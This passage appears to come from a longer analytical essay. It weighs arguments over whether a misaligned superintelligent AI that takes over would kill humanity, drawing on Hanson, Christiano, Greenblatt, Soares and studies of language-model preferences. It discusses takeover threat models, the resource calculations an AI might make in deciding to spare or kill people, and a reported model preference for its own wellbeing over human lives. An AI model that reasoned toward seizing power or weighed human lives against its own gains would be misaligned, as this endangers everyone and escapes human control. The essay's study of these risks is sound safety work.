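All these replies depend on the assumption that an AI's tastes will be alien. The economist Robin Hanson, who has argued with Yudkowsky about AI since 2008, attacked that assumption on the day the book came out. In *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, Hanson (2025) takes Yudkowsky and Soares to argue that we can learn little from a mind's origins about what it will want later, and that most of the things a powerful AI could want would lead it to kill us. He also takes them to argue that joy is rare among possible minds, so the AI's own future would contain little of value.

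Hanson objects that nothing in this reasoning is specific to AI, since selection and culture will change our descendants as well. If we divide future creatures into a small "us" and a big "them", he argues, the same reasoning implies that they will kill us and that we must stop them from ever existing. Some people told Hanson that AI is different because it may change faster, or because human desires are harder to reshape. He answers that culture also changes values quickly and makes people quite pliable.

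Yudkowsky and Soares can reply that their conclusion is about how AI minds are made, not about change as such. A child starts life with a human brain, among people who want to pass on the things they love, whereas an AI starts as random numbers. The passages Hanson quotes are about AIs made by "any method remotely resembling the current methods", and they allow that a machine could feel joy if its makers took enough care. Yudkowsky and Soares also don't think that only humans matter, and they say in *Why don’t you care about the values of any entities other than humans?* that they would extend their love to strange minds that humanity might build or meet among the stars. They could accept that their argument would also apply to our descendants if those descendants drifted as far from us as they expect AI to.

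Hanson also suspects that training tells us something about what a mind will want later. In a comment on a repost of Hanson's review, Falk Lieder argues that even our taste for artificial sweeteners was predictable, because evolution gives animals rough detectors for useful things such as sugar, and a rough detector will respond to a good imitation. Lieder concludes that AI developers could foresee similar failures and guard against them. Erich Grunewald replies that nobody could have predicted poetry or monasticism this way. Both may be right. If our survival depends on the details of what an AI wants, Yudkowsky and Soares need only those details to be unpredictable.

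One commenter quotes the philosopher Maarten Boudry, who points out that dog breeders selected ruthlessly against aggression and mostly got friendly animals. Boudry counts an animal as domesticated if humans control its reproduction, and by that test today's AI systems are domesticated too. But breeders worked with full-strength adult dogs over thousands of generations and could put down the ones that bit. AI developers have to select for friendliness while the AI is weak and hope it lasts once the AI is strong.

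Hanson thinks people might go on correcting AIs for a long time instead of having to get everything right early. A takeover would end that period, and our fate would then depend on the traits that earlier selection had given the AIs. Dog breeders never understood how a dog's mind works, and their results were crude, but most dogs like people. If training can give an AI even a crude liking for humans that survives its rise to power, Yudkowsky and Soares go too far in saying it would have no reason to keep us.

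## Would a little concern for humans be enough to keep them alive?

Even a slight concern for people could lead an AI to spare them if doing so took almost none of its resources. Paul Christiano, who helped invent the standard method of training language models on human feedback, made this objection in a 2023 comment on Soares's post *But why would the AI kill us?*. He guessed that killing everyone would add between a trillionth and a billionth to the resources an AI could otherwise get.

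Most of that gain is time. An AI that industrialises as fast as possible will wreck the climate and kill a lot of people. Christiano guesses that keeping the Earth livable would slow it down by more like a month than a year. A patient AI would lose very little by waiting a month, because the expansion of the universe carries distant galaxies out of reach over billions of years. Burning the biosphere for fuel would also save some time, but he considers that saving negligible.

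Christiano points out that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year. We would happily spend more than that on protecting the environment or respecting gods we are pretty sure don't exist.

Suppose an AI scores outcomes by its share of all reachable resources, from 0 to 1, plus a bonus k if humans live. If it kills everyone, it scores 1. If it spares them and this takes a billionth of the resources, it scores 1 − 0.000000001 + k. It spares them only if k is more than a billionth.

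That threshold is higher than it looks. By common estimates, about 20 billion galaxies are within reach, so a billionth of them is 20 galaxies. In this model, the AI values its last galaxy as much as its first. If it instead valued every doubling of its resources equally, the last 20 galaxies would be worth only about a 700-millionth of the gain from one galaxy to two, and a much weaker preference for keeping humans alive would be enough to save us.

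People who accept the model can still disagree about whether k is above zero, whether it applies to the humans who actually exist, and whether an AI would really give up so little by sparing them.

### Greenblatt's numbers

In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (September 2025), Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research guesses that a takeover by misaligned AIs would kill about 50 percent of living people in expectation (averaging over the ways it could go). He puts the chance of literal extinction at about 25 percent. He warns that these are low-effort notes on a very speculative subject.

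He first considers the risk that people die as a by-product of industrial expansion. He thinks it 85 percent likely that the AI has at least a small motive to keep humans alive, and 20 percent likely that a small motive isn't enough. That leaves about a 70 percent chance that such a motive exists and is enough. He then adjusts for a 30 percent chance that the AI cares much more than slightly, and for AIs that don't want to expand fast. His final estimate is a 25 percent chance that expansion kills a large fraction of people, including a 15 percent chance that it kills everyone.

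The takeover itself may also kill many people, because a weak AI might find it easier to win that way and other AIs could kill many in failed attempts. If expansion doesn't wipe us out, Greenblatt guesses that the struggle for power kills 25 percent of people in expectation, with a 5 percent chance of extinction. He adds an 8 percent chance of mass death, and 4 percent of extinction, from AIs that want to kill people or change them beyond recognition. Together with the risk from expansion, these bring the chance of extinction to roughly 25 percent. In the other 75 percent of cases, about 35 percent of people die, which adds about 25 points and brings the expected share of people killed to about half.

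An AI's slight concern for humans would mostly reduce the risk from its expansion, which accounts for 15 of the 25 percentage points of extinction risk. Greenblatt doesn't expect such concern to do much for people whose deaths would help the AI win.

### What counts as death

Greenblatt would count people as dead if an AI rewired their brains to approve of it, even if their hearts were still beating. He counts being emulated as survival if the person consents or would accept it on reflection, and as death otherwise. By extinction, he means that everyone is dead in this sense within 300 years of the takeover and because of it.

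But people would survive by his definition if the AI kept them in a shelter and boiled the oceans. He thinks this would take fewer resources than preserving the Earth, which would probably take less than a billionth of all resources. Keeping people only as emulations might take about a trillionth.

Part of the disagreement between Soares and Greenblatt is about what "death" means. Soares told Christiano that he counts it as killing us if the AI replaces us with an improved imitation. In reply to another commenter, he wrote that he could see no plausible continuation of humanity without something he would squarely call death, such as a fire that consumes everyone's bodies. If an AI scanned everyone, destroyed the bodies and ran the emulations in comfort, Soares would say that everyone had died, while Greenblatt would say that the people who were content with this on reflection had not.

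### Would it care at all?

Yudkowsky also estimates that keeping humans alive would take only a tiny share of an AI's resources. Seen from the Sun, the Earth covers about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the sky. If an AI enclosed the Sun in solar collectors, leaving a hole for our sunlight would mean giving up that fraction of the Sun's output. Yudkowsky compares this to asking Bernard Arnault for $77 of his $170 billion, and says Arnault would refuse.

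This is a share of one star's output, whereas Christiano's figure is a share of everything within reach, so the two aren't directly comparable. But Yudkowsky agrees that keeping us alive would take few resources. A human body runs on about 100 watts, he notes, so 800 gigawatts, a small fraction of the sunlight falling on Earth, would sustain everyone. He argues that an AI with no interest in us won't spare us just because the solar system is big. Arnault could spend $77 on anything if he wanted to, he writes, but whether he does depends almost entirely on whether he wants to. In the model, we die if k is zero, which Christiano and Greenblatt accept.

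Yudkowsky also gives a reason to expect k to be zero. If Arnault spent $77 on each thing he picked at random, he would run out of money before he reached three billion things, and there are far more possible things than that. Similarly, a mind with random preferences would probably not care about humans.

Christiano answers that an AI is more likely to care about us than about a random item on the list, because we would have created it, dealt with it, and looked like important actors in its world. He thinks minds form preferences messily, and that there are many ways to end up caring a little about such a civilization. He could see the chance that an AI cares a little about us falling to 50 percent, but not to 10. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, from *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that picking up preferences from one's surroundings is a human quirk,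 perhaps related to peer pressure. Even if a young AI did it, they mostly wouldn't expect the preference to survive once the AI began to reflect on and modify itself.

A commenter was also sceptical of Greenblatt's 85 percent and put the chance at 10 to 15 percent. The commenter describes an AI that loses 1 point for each human it kills and gains 1,000 points from each star it uses. Killing eight billion people would lose it as many points as it would gain from eight million stars, and the commenter thinks it would slow its expansion to avoid killing them. But this AI would let everyone die if saving them meant giving up as much as Christiano estimates, because a billionth of the reachable universe is about two trillion stars, and even a trillionth is about two billion.

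The example shows how weak "caring a little" can be if an AI adds up everything it likes. Humans often don't think that way. Few of us would wipe out an inhabited planet to gain an empty galaxy, however useful the galaxy would be. A commenter on Soares's post thinks an AI trained on human culture could easily pick up a similar respect for the boundaries of other beings. It wouldn't need to like humans in particular, and it wouldn't create any, but it would leave us alone because we were already here. It would do so however much it could gain by breaking that rule, whereas a small preference can always be outweighed by a bigger one.

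### What today's models choose

Researchers have tried to measure how much current models value human lives. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 language models to choose between two outcomes at a time, drawn from a list of 500. They asked about each pair in both orders, then gave each outcome the numerical value that best predicted the choices. The largest models were surprisingly consistent. They preferred A to B, B to C and C to A in less than 1 percent of sampled triples.

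The researchers estimated exchange rates between goods by varying the quantity of each and fitting a curve, U(N) = a ln(N) + b, to the value of N units. In GPT-4o's preferences, one Japanese life was worth roughly ten American lives, and the model's own wellbeing ranked above that of a middle-class American.

These rates depend on what the model is doing. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, collected more than 1.2 million choices from five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6. They put the same questions to each model with no context and while it was writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. Across 50 outcomes, the broad order of the categories stayed the same, but the exchange rates, such as how many lives in one region a model treats as equal to one in another, shifted by a factor of 2.47 at the median.

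A ten-to-one bias between nationalities is ugly, but it is far smaller than a billion to one. Someone on Christiano's side can argue that these models give every group of humans far more weight than is needed to keep them alive, and that a factor of 2.47 makes no difference.

However, none of these choices were between human survival and a galaxy. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that good behaviour in training is fairly weak evidence of what an AI will do once it is smarter and has vastly more options. The context effects give this argument some support, since if a model's values shift when it writes a video script, they might shift further after it takes over the world. There is also a selection problem. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models tended to be more averse to coercive power, which is good news about takeover. But an AI that has taken over anyway probably isn't one of the models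 that gave the reassuring answers.

### Would it care about us, or about something like us?

*If Anyone Builds It* considers an AI that picks up a preference for "free people getting what they want" and spends a millionth or a billionth of the universe on it. Yudkowsky and Soares's top guess is that the hope of surviving this way is an illusion, because the AI's other preferences would distort this one. Humans like to preserve nature, but with enough technology we might remove the larvae that eat other animals alive, or at least give their victims an anaesthetic. An AI that liked to preserve humans would probably want to change some things about us too.

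"Concern for humans" could also mean many things. An AI might grant every wish until someone wished for the end of humanity. It might hold people to the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years, or decide that all life forms count as people and build a paradise for nematodes. Yudkowsky and Soares offer these as illustrations, not predictions.

In the model, our protection depends on how much larger a bonus the AI gets from us than it could get from a substitute. If edited humans would please it just as much, k gives it no reason to keep the originals, even if k is large.

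This is a strong argument against expecting a good future, but a weaker one for expecting everyone to die, since people are still alive in the world stuck in the 2020s. Soares told Christiano that, compared with losing the rest of the universe, it doesn't much matter to him whether humanity ends up on a spare asteroid or in an alien zoo. Carl Shulman, a researcher who has long written about AI risk, objected that most people care a lot more about whether they and their families will be killed. He argued that if the claim that everyone will die is false, people shouldn't use it to win support.

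### Outside buyers

An AI that doesn't care about us might still keep us alive, because it could meet aliens who would offer it something in exchange. Greenblatt thinks this could work even if only a tiny fraction of aliens would do so.

In a stranger version of this argument, the parties never meet. In acausal trade, parties who can't communicate each do what the other wants because they predict that the other will do the same. Christiano suggests that humans who kept control of their own AI could simulate AIs that wrongly believe they have won, and reward the ones that behave kindly. Suppose our AI thought there was a one-in-a-million chance that it was in such a test, and the reward was 1 percent of a universe. Its expected gain from sparing us would be a hundred-millionth of a universe, ten times what it would give up in the model. But other simulators might reward something else, and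 Greenblatt admits that those who could use their resources to save us may have better uses for them. Soares has called one argument of this kind mumbo-jumbo.

Soares concedes more about ordinary aliens. He agrees that an AI might plausibly save our brain-states and sell them, and says he isn't arguing with high confidence against humanity having a small future in an alien zoo, or even around a star of our own. The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* goes further, calling a sale to aliens the most plausible story Yudkowsky and Soares know in which humanity goes on living. In that story, the aliens buy a record of Earth and run digital copies of humans for their own purposes, so whether everyone really died is open to debate.

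That is a real exception to the book's title, but it may not save anyone now alive. An AI that expects to meet a buyer in a million years can keep files of people until then. It needs living people only if the buyers insist on an unbroken history or would punish it for killing them.

### When sparing people gets expensive

*But why would the AI kill us?* gives two more reasons for an AI to kill us. Soares points out that it can harvest both the Sun and the biosphere, as long as living things yield more energy than it takes to collect them, and that taking the Sun's light would freeze the Earth anyway. But this barely increases what the AI would give up by sparing us.

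His other reason is that people who have just built one superintelligence could build another, which might be a real threat to the first. He thinks it would be easier to take us apart than to watch us all forever. Shulman replies that several superintelligent police officers for every human would use few resources compared with the energy in our food, let alone with a trillionth of all resources. Shulman seems right about an AI that has already won, but one that is still fighting for control has fewer guards to spare and much more to lose.

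An impatient AI would give up far more by sparing humans. If it valued gains 1 percent less for each year it had to wait, a month's delay would reduce the value of everything it could gain by about 0.08 percent, more than 800,000 times the billionth in the model. Greenblatt notes that impatient AIs are less likely to take over, since they would care less about distant rewards and be more willing to accept a deal from us.

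Rivalry between AIs could be worse still. If two AIs each double their industry every month and will divide the universe in proportion to their size, one that pauses for a month to protect humans ends up half as big as the other and gets a third of the universe instead of half. Christiano thinks this kind of conflict is the most likely reason humanity would die after a takeover. The rivals could avoid it by agreeing to spare us, but they would have to care enough to raise the issue when they negotiate.

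Soares doesn't expect long fights over resources, because he thinks a single AI could quickly gain a decisive lead. An AI with that lead would give up less by keeping humans alive. Christiano remarks that on views like Soares's, keeping the Earth livable should delay the AI by hours or days, not months. Very slight concern for humans would therefore be most likely to save them in the case the book describes, where one AI is overwhelmingly powerful.

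Greenblatt also worries that an AI might care slightly about humans but never get around to acting on it. Human organisations almost never act on extremely small priorities that are unrelated to their other work, even when these would take few resources.

### Changed estimates

In the comments on Soares's post, Greenblatt first gave a 50 percent chance that a takeover kills more than 99 percent of people and, if it does, a two-thirds chance that it kills everyone, which makes extinction about 33 percent likely. He later lowered the 50 percent to about 20 percent, and in his 2025 notes he put the chance of extinction at 25 percent.

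In a 2026 reply to those notes, *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, the researcher John Clark Levin expects either relatively few deaths or outright extinction. On average, he expects a takeover to kill about 89 percent of people. He thinks an AI is unlikely to kill billions by accident and leave the rest alone, because humans would fight back if they saw the oceans about to boil. His argument is a good objection to scenarios in which people see the danger coming and can still act. It is weaker if the AI already has all the power, because the AI could then move people into shelters before it heated the oceans.

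Christiano has become much more worried about takeover itself. In September, in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he estimated a 4 percent chance that we would irreversibly lose control of AI within a year and a 15 percent chance within three. He wrote that if we permanently lose control of a superintelligence, "most people could die." By November he put the chance for the coming year closer to 10 percent than to 1 percent (Patel's interview *Paul Christiano*, 2026).

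That month he also told an audience in Toronto that an AI accident was the most likely cause of death for most of them (Gibbs, 2026, *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*). This sounds closer to Yudkowsky and Soares than his 2023 comment did, but he could believe it without having changed his view of what happens after a takeover. Cancer, the leading cause of death in Canada, accounts for about a quarter of deaths. If a takeover were slightly more likely than not in the audience's lifetime, and killed half of them, AI would be a more likely cause of death for them than cancer.
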